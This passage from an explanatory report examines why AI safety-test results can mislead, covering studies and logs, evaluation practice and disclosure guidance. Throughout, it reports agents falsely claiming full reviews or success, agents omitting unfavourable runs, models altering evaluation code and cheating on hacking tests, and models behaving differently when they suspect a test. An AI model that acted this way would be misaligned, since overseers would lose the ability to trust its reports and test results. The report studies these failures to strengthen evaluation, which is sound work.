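All the corrections described above need the judge's verdicts and a sample of the answers. Most readers have only a summary from whoever ran the test, possibly an AI agent or the company that built the model.

### Agents that report work they did not do

Smyth and colleagues published the most detailed measurement of models' reports on their own work, OverclaimBench, in September 2026. They gave agents five review jobs: auditing the security of a billing service, checking an infrastructure configuration, deciding whether a payments service was ready for release, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's next round of work from 519 documents. In the prompt, they asked each agent to explain what its review had covered. Eight commercial models ran in their developers' own coding tools, and four open-weight models ran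 in Claude Code. Each model ran each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

The researchers used tool calls to measure what the agent read. They counted a file as opened if a tool's output included at least one line found in no other file, whether the agent or a helper agent had called the tool. This rule is generous, because a keyword search that displays one such line is enough. In 17.8% of the runs counted as complete reviews because every file was opened, the agent read less than half of the lines.

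Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of these they explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 213 they did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, and these reports make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Omissions are subtler, as when GPT-5.6 Terra opened 136 of 221 code files and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true but misleading.

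To find out whether the unread files mattered, the researchers had planted between one and four defects in each set of files.

| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, falsely claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, did not mention the gap | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, admitted the gap | 152 | 76.8% |

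Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened everything. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, so the false claim itself did not cause the misses. (Many of those admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot.) But someone who reads an honest report knows that part of the work remains.

Tool calls show which files an agent opened, but a Claude model, Opus 4.8, judged whether each agent's report was honest about this. Three of the twelve tested models were also Claude models. Opus 4.8 judged that they misled in 73% of their incomplete runs, compared with 94% for the three GPT-5.6 models. Self-preference could explain some of that difference, although the tasks may also have been unusually hard on Claude, because the researchers refined them by trying them on Claude Opus. The judge assessed every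 incomplete run eight times and reached the same verdict each time for 91% of them, which shows that it was consistent but doesn't show that it was accurate. Leniency towards Claude would make the overall figure of 80.4% too low.

In a separate experiment with six models, requiring agents to delegate work to helpers raised the average share of files opened from 87% to 97%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%.

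These percentages come from five tasks that the researchers made large and intricate, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They are not estimates of how often agents mislead people in general.

### False reports in everyday use

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026) gives a better idea of everyday rates. The researchers took a random sample of 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and compared each report with the agent's earlier actions. They found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support.

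They also sorted 339 such claims into categories, using a different set of conversations:

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after sending the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | "All clean", based on a line showing only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An untested guess about the cause of a fault, stated as fact |
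| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on the health of an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a claim can belong to two categories. They also depend on how the researchers chose the cases, each of which began with a user challenging a claim and ended with the agent admitting or correcting the error. Users notice when a promised feature does not work but rarely notice a wrong count or a skipped check, so the real share of overstated success is probably lower.

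In most of the examples, the agent had done some real work. The agent that wrote "Done" had passed 225 tests, so a reader looking for signs of effort would have found plenty.

An agent can also unintentionally give a false report. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 519 tasks on copies of consumer websites, first normally and then with a fault added. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to a shop. The altered site said that the return had succeeded but did not record it, and the agent finished without checking the order.

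Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared 99–100% of the altered runs finished. Depending on the agent, 54–85% of the runs declared finished had failed. The other two agents, built on Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, declared about 65% of runs finished, but more than half of those had failed too. Declaring a run finished is not always a claim of success, and newer models may check more carefully. The same faults lowered people's pass rate on a first attempt by 10 points, compared with an average of 23 points for the six agents.

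The shopping example would not count as an overclaim under Smyth and colleagues' definition, because nothing in the agent's transcript contradicts its belief that the return went through. Somebody has to check the shop's records to find out whether it did.

### When an agent reports a safety test

All these studies concern ordinary work, such as reviewing files, writing code and shopping. No published study seems to measure how often agents misreport safety tests they have run, so the share of statements like "the model passed" that are false is unknown. But agents have the same opportunities for error when they run safety tests.

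Suppose an agent has to send 100 hostile requests to model A, whose observed attack success rate is 46%. The agent sends only 60, and the judge flags 28 of the answers. If the agent reports 28 successful attacks in 100 requests, A's pass rate appears to be 72% instead of 54%.

Agents also have a reason to skip work in safety testing that they don't have in most other tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to review code for security problems, and an agent may be even more reluctant to send requests for malicious code. If it leaves out the worst requests, the target model faces an easier test.

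A safety test is easier to check than a file review because an ordinary program can send the requests, count the verdicts and calculate the rate, leaving the agent to write only the surrounding text. The tester then does not have to trust the agent's account of how many requests were sent, as long as the agent cannot change the program. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that altered evaluation code so that it reported success whatever the result.

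The closest evidence comes from agents that ran experiments and wrote papers about them. In the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems. A judge based on GPT-6 Astra checked whether the 135 papers matched the work behind them, and only 21 passed. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run.

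Results attributed to the wrong model are easy to miss. If model A scored 46% and model B scored 60%, an agent that swapped them would report two numbers that both appear in the result files. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a simple search for matching values, it accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers. A stricter program that also compared the surrounding labels was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it approved. But most of the numbers it could not confirm were also correct, so a number that fails this check needs a closer look but isn't necessarily wrong.

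The count of 21 passes also depends on which model is the judge. On a sample of 30 papers, a judge based on Claude Opus 5.5 passed twice as many as the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, though both ranked the groups of developers in the same order. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, because GPT-6 Astra gave 11 of the 21 passes to its own papers.

Benchmark results can have similar problems even when no agent writes a paper. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of recorded results on 174 tasks. The audit found false claims of completion and passing answers with no traceable computation behind them.

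### Choosing which results to report

A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment in which the research organisation Epoch AI had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 try to invent a better way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time. When progress stalled, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 wrote that its own repeats had no purpose except to turn up a version of the model with a better score. In the write-ups, Sol left the repeated runs out and Fable 5 gave them only a brief mention.

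After Epoch AI removed such gains and accounted for slower training, Sol had achieved 15% of the improvement from a recent human-designed method, and Fable 5 had achieved none. Both write-ups also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods were unhelpful, borrowed from earlier work, or both.

Agents can be just as selective about judges. In another research experiment, agents asked several AI tools to review their drafts. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, they gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited it in their final reports. The human experts rejected both papers. A safety tester could similarly run eight judges and publish the lowest attack success rate.

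Developers have more opportunities to pick a lucky result than agents do, because they train many versions of a model before releasing one. Suppose a developer has ten private versions, each with a true attack success rate of 10%, and tests each on 100 requests. If the results are independent, the lowest measured rate will be about 5.7% on average. The developer can release that version and truthfully publish its score, but the apparent improvement is due to luck, as is the high score of the best of 30 equally weak jailbreaks.

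Checking only the bad results has a similar effect, and even careful people can do it unintentionally. A developer who suspects false alarms might reread only the flagged answers and remove the mistaken flags. Each change would be correct, but the estimated rate for model A would be 38%, the same as multiplying by precision, when the true rate is 50%.

The choice of test settings can also change a score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that when Epoch AI changed only the software that gives a coding agent its tools, the score of one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, moved by up to 15 percentage points. A developer who tries several set-ups and publishes the best score is reporting a real result, but users with other software may not get the same performance.

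Leaving out test items can also change a pass rate. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in a coding benchmark when testing o3 and o4-mini, because of technical problems with the rest. If a model solves 70% of 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be as low as 67%. That difference is small, and OpenAI disclosed the number. The same omission would matter much more in a safety test with a 99% pass rate, because the model would fail about 5 of the 477 requests and could fail as many as 23 more among those left out.

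The choice of counting rule can sometimes change a result greatly. METR (2026), an independent testing organisation, estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time the task takes a human. The model sometimes cheated, and the estimate was 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR published all three figures and stressed how uncertain the measurement was. Publishing only one could have made the model seem either unremarkable or exceptionally capable, depending on the figure chosen.

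### Z.ai's claims beside CAISI's measurements

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 sets out Z.ai's claims next to the centre's own results:

| Subject | Z.ai's published claim | CAISI's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | Strongest open model, roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Probably the strongest open-weight model, but well below Opus 4.6 on a private test |
| Cyber capability | None | Similar to Opus 4.6 |
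| Agent hijacking | None | Resisted all public attacks, but weaker than US closed models against tailored ones |
| Safeguards | None | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused to develop exploits |

CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published figures on the two benchmarks it used to check its own set-up. CAISI and Z.ai disagree about how GLM-5.2 compares with Claude more broadly. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The scores were closer on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of repairs to real software, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%.

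Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, so a larger gap on the private test might mean that GLM-5.2's training had prepared it unusually well for public tests. But the two tests also measure different skills. Z.ai had limited its claim to standard coding benchmarks and similar token use, and CAISI did not reproduce those conditions exactly. CAISI's results show that the claim does not extend to coding in general, though many readers would have taken it that way.

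The mathematics scores show how a legitimate setting can favour a model. CAISI prompted for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, as Z.ai recommends. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. On one set of competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%, a smaller difference than the prompt made.

Z.ai published nothing on safeguards, so readers cannot tell whether it ran no tests or kept the results private. Assuming the worst would be a mistake, because Z.ai's model compared well with other Chinese open-weight models in CAISI's jailbreak tests. Z.ai could have published a similar comparison, and could have left out the exploit tasks.

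### The case for developer testing

Developers can test a model before anyone else has it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI's assessment is dated July 8. For about three weeks, the public could download the model but had no independent safeguards results from CAISI. Open weights can't be recalled after release, so only a test before release could have prevented a serious problem from spreading.

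Developers also see more than outsiders do. They can read hidden reasoning, compare versions with and without filters, and study how people use the model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 warns that the model can pass on claims from its helper agents without verifying them, which matters when it is asked to summarise a large test. Such warnings can appear alongside advertising. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, noted that OpenAI announced a record score while admitting in its system card that the model sometimes cheats.

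Published scores are often accurate. Epoch AI ran its own tests on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, for leading models released between 2023 and 2025. Most developers' figures were close to Epoch's, and systematic exaggeration was rare. But GPQA is public, so a developer who inflates a score is likely to be caught. Nobody outside the developer can repeat a refusal test that uses private requests and an unpublished judge, so the GPQA result is only weak evidence about whether published safety scores are accurate.

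The conflict of interest is strongest when developers test their own models. A poor result can delay a release or put off customers, and the same company decides whether to investigate it, rerun the test or publish it. Outside testers have interests too. CAISI, for instance, is a US government body that compares American models with Chinese ones. But an outsider who chooses the test requests independently can find problems that a developer's own test was not designed to find.

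OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had reduced false claims of success after finding them in o3. It did this by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models that admitted failure. The three versions of the later GPT-5.6 still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Both findings may be right, because OpenAI trained on impossible tasks, while the OverclaimBench tasks are feasible but long.

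## What full logs contain and what reading them reveals

Smyth and colleagues could show that agents had misreported their work because they had a transcript of every run. Checking a pass rate requires the same kind of evidence. A *log* contains a test's transcripts, the judge's records and all the settings.

Nobody can audit a total without a log. Model A's 54 passes in 100 requests might all be refusals, or they might be 44 refusals and ten failed connections that the test program saved as blank answers and the judge marked harmless. In the second case, A would have refused 44 of the 90 requests that reached it, and its pass rate would be 49% instead of 54%.

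### What a usable log holds

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues divide an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts. They can be difficult to reconstruct later because they can come from the benchmark, the provider and the *scaffold*, which is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The execution is the sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results. The outputs are the final submission and its grading, including what the grader read and which rubric it applied.

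For a comparison of two models' safety, a usable log needs at least these items:

| Item | What it makes possible |
| --- | --- |
| Every input as sent, including system prompts | Checking that each model got the intended request, and repeating the test |
| Every output, with tool calls and visible reasoning | Judging the answers again under another rubric |
| The judge's input, rubric and verdict | Measuring the judge's errors, and finding answers that reached it incomplete |
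| Model version and provider | Separating a change in the model from a change in its filters or hosting |
| Settings | Finding differences in how the two models ran |
| Version of the test code | Working out which results a later-discovered bug affects |
| Errors, retries and excluded runs | Recalculating the rate under another rule for missing answers |
| A label for trial or final runs | Checking whether the tester adjusted the test on the results it reports |

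Retries can turn a one-shot rate into something closer to a best-of-k rate. If a program asks again whenever an answer has the wrong format, and refusals usually do, the model gets extra chances to comply. A model that complies 10% of the time would comply 19% of the time with one retry after every refusal.

Trial runs are normal because testers have to try out their prompts and rubrics. Under the NAAIMES guide, evaluators should document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If nobody labels the trial runs, an outsider cannot tell an abandoned trial from an unwelcome result that the tester left out.

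Here is one record from an invented test in which the forbidden information is a recipe for blue soup:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Run | Final run, request 17 of 100, first attempt |
| Target model | Model A, March version, through the developer's public service |
| Settings | No system prompt, temperature 1.0, medium reasoning effort, limit of 2,000 tokens |
| Test code | Version 4.2 |
| Request | Placeholder asking for the recipe |
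| Answer | "I can't share that recipe, but the colour comes from red cabbage and baking soda." |
| Judge | Model J, version 2, given the request and the full answer |
| Rubric | Harmful if the answer gives any part of the recipe |
| Verdict | Harmful, because the answer names two ingredients |
| Errors and retries | One time-out before the answer arrived |

Another tester might count an answer as harmful only if someone could cook the soup from it. Under that rubric this answer is harmless, and the tester can tell this from the stored text without access to model A. If 9 of A's 46 flagged answers and 25 of B's 60 are partial in the same way, the attack success rates become 37% and 35%, and the 14-point gap nearly disappears. The tester couldn't calculate this from the original verdicts alone, because they don't show which flagged answers were partial.

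### A method for reading logs

One person can read 100 short answers in an afternoon, but tests of agents produce far more text. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) set out a method for reading it. The team includes staff from CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

The tester begins with a purpose, such as finding out whether the test worked as intended, and gathers the logs into a searchable database. The tester then reads some of the logs by hand. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that hit a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. This reading lets the tester narrow the purpose to a question about something visible in the text. The tester then builds a *scanner*, a program or model that searches transcripts for a pattern,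 and checks its results against human labels before using them.

The researchers' worked example used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking exercises, with ten runs of each. The models did worse than expected, and the low-scoring transcripts contained refusals. Some agents described the next step as too dangerous, and others gave up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed clear refusals, because models phrase them in many ways. So the researchers had a model sort whole transcripts into four classes: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. In early trials, this model sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of classifying the transcript.

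The scanner chose the right class for 99.0% of 400 labelled transcripts, but this figure has some weaknesses. A single researcher supplied the labels, and the paper names both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 as the scanning model. The check also led the team to widen its definition of indirect refusal to include agents that abandoned a task by calling it unsolvable, and they then checked the revised scanner against the same labelled set. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing a scanner on transcripts that weren't used to refine its rubric.

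Scanners do much worse when the question calls for judgement. Kirgis and colleagues studied τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles a simulated customer's requests under an airline's written policy. They found that the benchmark itself was at fault in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an expected answer that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. After they removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. The two averages imply a rate of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

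The researchers had started from tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they might have mistaken some hard tasks for faulty ones. But they checked each task by hand, and a team at Amazon that reviewed the tasks separately agreed with them on 41 of the 50.

The two models used as scanners were less dependable. The human check confirmed 23 of the 35 tasks that GPT-5 flagged and 24 of the 33 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged. Both scanners found nearly every faulty task, but relying on GPT-5 alone would have meant discarding 12 sound tasks as well. Because the scanners checked only failed runs, such mistakes would tend to remove tasks that agents had fairly failed and raise the scores further.

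A scanner is a judge of transcripts, and the tester has to measure its true and false positive rates for each behaviour. If the behaviour is rare and serious, it makes sense to tolerate false alarms, because a person can check a handful of flagged transcripts. As with any judge, people also need to read a sample of the transcripts it did not flag. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes starting with scanners that flagged too much and then refining their rubrics. False alarms fell considerably when CAISI gave the scanners each task's intended solution.

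### Refusals, wrong formats and settings with no effect

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 private hacking tasks. Staff read a sample of failed attempts and saw that one model tended to refuse, and the lengths of the transcripts then showed how often. About 30% of that model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of the same refusal, usually sent through the tool for submitting answers. The model called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The test program marked each refusal as a wrong answer, so the final score did not distinguish refusing a task from being unable to do it.

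This error is dangerous when people use a capability test to judge how much a model could help an attacker. If a model refuses in 30% of runs and solves the task in 28%, it has succeeded in 40% of the runs where it tried. Someone who gets past the refusals may then have a much more capable assistant than the 28% score suggests.

Another model's transcripts contained warnings about the developer's usage policy in 31% of cases, so the developer's rules may have affected that score too. Two other models hardly reasoned at all, although AISI had set their reasoning effort to "high", so a report listing only the settings would have been misleading. AISI does not establish whether the provider's service failed to apply the setting or the models hardly reasoned despite it.

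Faults in how a company hosts a model can raise the model's pass rate on safety tests. If the host formats requests incorrectly or cuts answers short, the model may produce garbled text, and a judge will usually find nothing harmful in it. Reading even a few of the passing answers should reveal the problem.

Some errors come from how the grader handles formats. On two τ-Bench tasks, the automatic grader marked correct actions as wrong because the data types didn't match. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a research benchmark that accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

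Logs can also reveal differences between models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo each succeeded in all five attempts on about the same share of the valid τ-Bench tasks. But on the 13 tasks where the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the airline's policy, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in.

### Scores reached by a shortcut

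Agents sometimes reach the required result without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester implemented it. The definition does not depend on the model's intentions. The paper distinguishes *solution contamination*, where the agent finds information that gives the answer away, from *grader gaming*, where the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without solving the problem.

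They searched CAISI's past logs for both:

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Runs solved this way (lower bound) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench | Finding published solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing the checks without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, on known software flaws | Causing the required effect without using the flaw | 4.8% |

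In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several models read each transcript with a rubric, the task's intended solution and the original score, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed each successful case. The rates are lower bounds because people did not read all the transcripts that these models left unflagged.

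A low average rate of false passes can hide an unfair comparison between models. All five SWE-bench runs that passed the checks without a real repair came from OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the five models tested. They make up 0.2% of all runs but 1% of o4-mini's 498, so its score was about one percentage point too high relative to the others. CAISI's *Background* notes that a loophole in effect penalises models that stick to the purpose of the task.

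Unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* measured attempts by newer models in hacking tests, using a model to monitor their reasoning and actions. All five models tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates cannot be compared with CAISI's, which count only successful attempts. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated any published result.

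Asking a model about its run cannot replace reading the log. When AISI asked models about their own runs, the models did not reliably admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

A model has few opportunities to take such shortcuts in a test with one request and one written answer. They matter more when an agent has tools, and when a developer uses a low score on a hacking test as evidence that a model is safe to release.

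### Models that recognise a test

Transcripts can show which details reveal that a model is being tested. Dubois and colleagues note that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". That path was good evidence of a test, so it could lead to *test awareness*, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being evaluated.

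The written reasoning of current models often mentions being evaluated. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real uses, so models sometimes suspect a test when there is none.

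The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes experimental support for this from OpenAI and Apollo Research. Models took more covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules, when the researchers removed statements about being tested from their written reasoning, and fewer when the researchers added such statements. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be.

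Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction. In their test of whether models respect warnings, all six models did worse than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. What a model thought the test was for seemed to matter more than whether it recognized a test. Runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which gave it a reason to ignore the warnings. The researchers caution that the test cases only approximately match real ones.

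*EvalDetectBench* (2026) mentions another way awareness could make a model look worse. The model may behave badly because it realises that actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

Other studies found small effects or none. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. So testers cannot assume that awareness has inflated a pass rate, or apply a fixed correction for it. They have to measure the effect for each model and test.

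A model's silence about being tested also doesn't show that it believed the situation was real. Some models decide how much to reason and may write nothing at the moment that matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and concluded that testers need to distinguish what a model represents internally from what it writes. Asking the model later doesn't settle whether it recognized the test. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, a model that can identify a test when asked may not have done so while answering. That paper also cites evidence that models may behave more safely because they learned about evaluations in training, even when they never mention being evaluated. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk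 report that its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe.

All this makes a pass weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use. Suppose a model passes 98 of 100 requests. It mentions a test in 80 runs and passes all of them. It doesn't mention one in the other 20, and it fails two of those. The pass rate is 98% overall but 90% in the runs where the model doesn't mention a test. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, the lower figure may be the better guide, but it rests on only 20 runs, and in some of those the model may have recognised the test without saying so. The requests that made it suspicious may also have been the easiest to refuse.

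A pass under these conditions still shows that the model can refuse the request, but it doesn't show whether the model would refuse a real user. Records of real use can help to answer that. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### A complete log can still be false

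The discussion so far has assumed that the log is genuine. But a developer could change three verdicts in a complete log, or publish only the best of ten genuine logs. Showing that a log is complete therefore takes different evidence from showing that it is authentic.

A *digital signature* makes it possible to detect changes made to a log after it was signed. The tester signs the log file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the tester signed. If someone else alters even one word, the check fails. But the tester can sign an invented log as easily as a real one, so a signature identifies who vouches for the records without proving that they are true.

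*Hash-linked records* make it harder for the tester to rewrite a log afterwards. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same code. Each record's hash includes the previous one:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Changing record 40 changes h₄₀ and every later hash, including the last. This exposes an edit only if somebody outside the tester's control received the last hash when the run ended. Otherwise, the tester could edit the record and recalculate the chain. The chain also covers only one run, so the tester could still drop an unfavourable run. Depositing the request list, the settings and the planned number of runs with an outsider before starting makes this harder, though a private, unregistered run would still go unnoticed.

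An outsider can also rerun the test, which doesn't require trusting the log. A rerun is good for detecting large exaggerations but poor for detecting small ones, because the model's answers vary. If a log shows 46 successful attacks on model A and a rerun produces 52, the difference could easily be due to chance or to an update to the model or its filters. Rerunning only the judge on the stored answers takes less compute and is usually more exact, but it cannot show that the target model wrote those answers.

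The strongest technical evidence comes from *attested execution*. Some processors can run a program in isolation and sign a statement that identifies the program by its hash, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. With suitable software, an outsider can confirm that a particular test program, loaded with particular model weights, produced a particular log. The outsider must still trust the manufacturer and trust that the chip resists tampering. Attestation does not show that the requests were well chosen, that the public product uses the same weights, or that the developer ran the program only once. If a tester reaches a closed model through its developer's service, attestation on the tester's own computer proves only what the service returned.

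These methods work best together. A developer could register the plan, run the test on attested hardware and let an outsider repeat part of it. If an independent tester runs the whole test and keeps the log, the developer has no chance to edit it, but readers then have to trust the tester.

### Reasons to keep logs private

SWE-bench publishes transcripts for its leaderboard entries. After users discovered that agents could find future versions of the code in a project's history, others could use these transcripts to assess how much this had affected the published results.

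Safety-test logs are harder to publish because they may contain working attacks and the dangerous answers those attacks produced. Publishing private test items also spoils them, because developers may then train on them, deliberately or not. Logs of real use raise privacy questions, and CAISI mentions commercial secrecy as another reason to withhold transcripts.

Testers sometimes lack the full log. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it did not have full access to their reasoning. Only the developer could have supplied the missing reasoning.

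Removing the dangerous passages from a log also removes evidence that a second judge needs. If the tester blacks out the ingredients in the soup example, nobody else can decide whether the answer was harmful under either rubric. Summaries have a similar weakness. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an audit tool that searched two scientific benchmarks for faults. On one, full transcripts raised the share of faults found from 83.3% to 91.7% for one model. On the other, only summaries of transcripts were available, and they did not consistently improve the results.

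A better arrangement is to give selected outsiders the full log under controlled access, as Kirgis and colleagues recommend, and to publish whatever is safe. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest for future tests. A tester can also publish an identifier, a verdict and any error for every request without revealing its text, which lets others compare two models request by request and calculate the uncertainty. Adding a hash of each full record would let a later reviewer with access confirm that the record had not changed since publication. Each hash would also need to cover a random secret value, or someone could check guesses at a short answer against it.

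## What must be disclosed before two passes can be compared

Most readers never see a full log, so they depend on what the tester publishes. Governments have begun to advise testers on what to publish, but most of their guidance is voluntary, and the most detailed parts do not cover refusal tests.

### Official guidance as of December 2026

The main US document is NIST AI 800-2, which covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST published a first draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31, but does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The draft is voluntary and deals mostly with capabilities, though CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a separate NIST draft from August, helps organisations design tests around their own needs. Such tests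 may suit each organisation but are hard to compare with one another.

The July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) builds on the first NIST draft and is also not binding. Its scope excludes red-team testing (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), refusal testing and the interpretation of results. It therefore has no rules on which attacks to use, how many attempts to count or what rate is good enough when comparing two models' refusals.

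Applying the guide to refusal tests can cause mistakes. In a capability test, the guide allows evaluators to reword prompts from run to run to reduce refusals, because refusals hide what a model can do. In a safety test, rewording a request until the model complies is an attack, and a tester who did this for only one of two models would make that model look less safe.

NAAIMES also advises using the same rubric and grader for every model, so that differences in judging do not affect the comparison. This is good advice, but the same judge can still make different errors on different models' answers, which is how Models A and B ended up with a false gap of 14 points. The guide also recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, which would reveal the problem if the tester looked at each model's answers separately.

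*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canadian members of the same network published by Canada's industry department (ISED), partly fills the gap. It covers evaluations in general and discusses jailbreak tests directly. It lists the minimum that evaluators should disclose: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

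The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with three qualities:

| Quality | Meaning | Examples of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal validity | The result is accurate for the test setting | Large enough samples, repeated runs, no test data in training |
| External validity | The result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test | A record of how the test differs from real conditions |
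| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions | Independent reproduction, or data and code released securely to the EU's AI Office |

The Code also requires developers to test their safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks, to the extent that they rely on those safeguards in deciding to accept a risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires these developers to evaluate their models. Regulators will presume that developers who follow the Code comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission says developers who do not sign it must show compliance in other ways.

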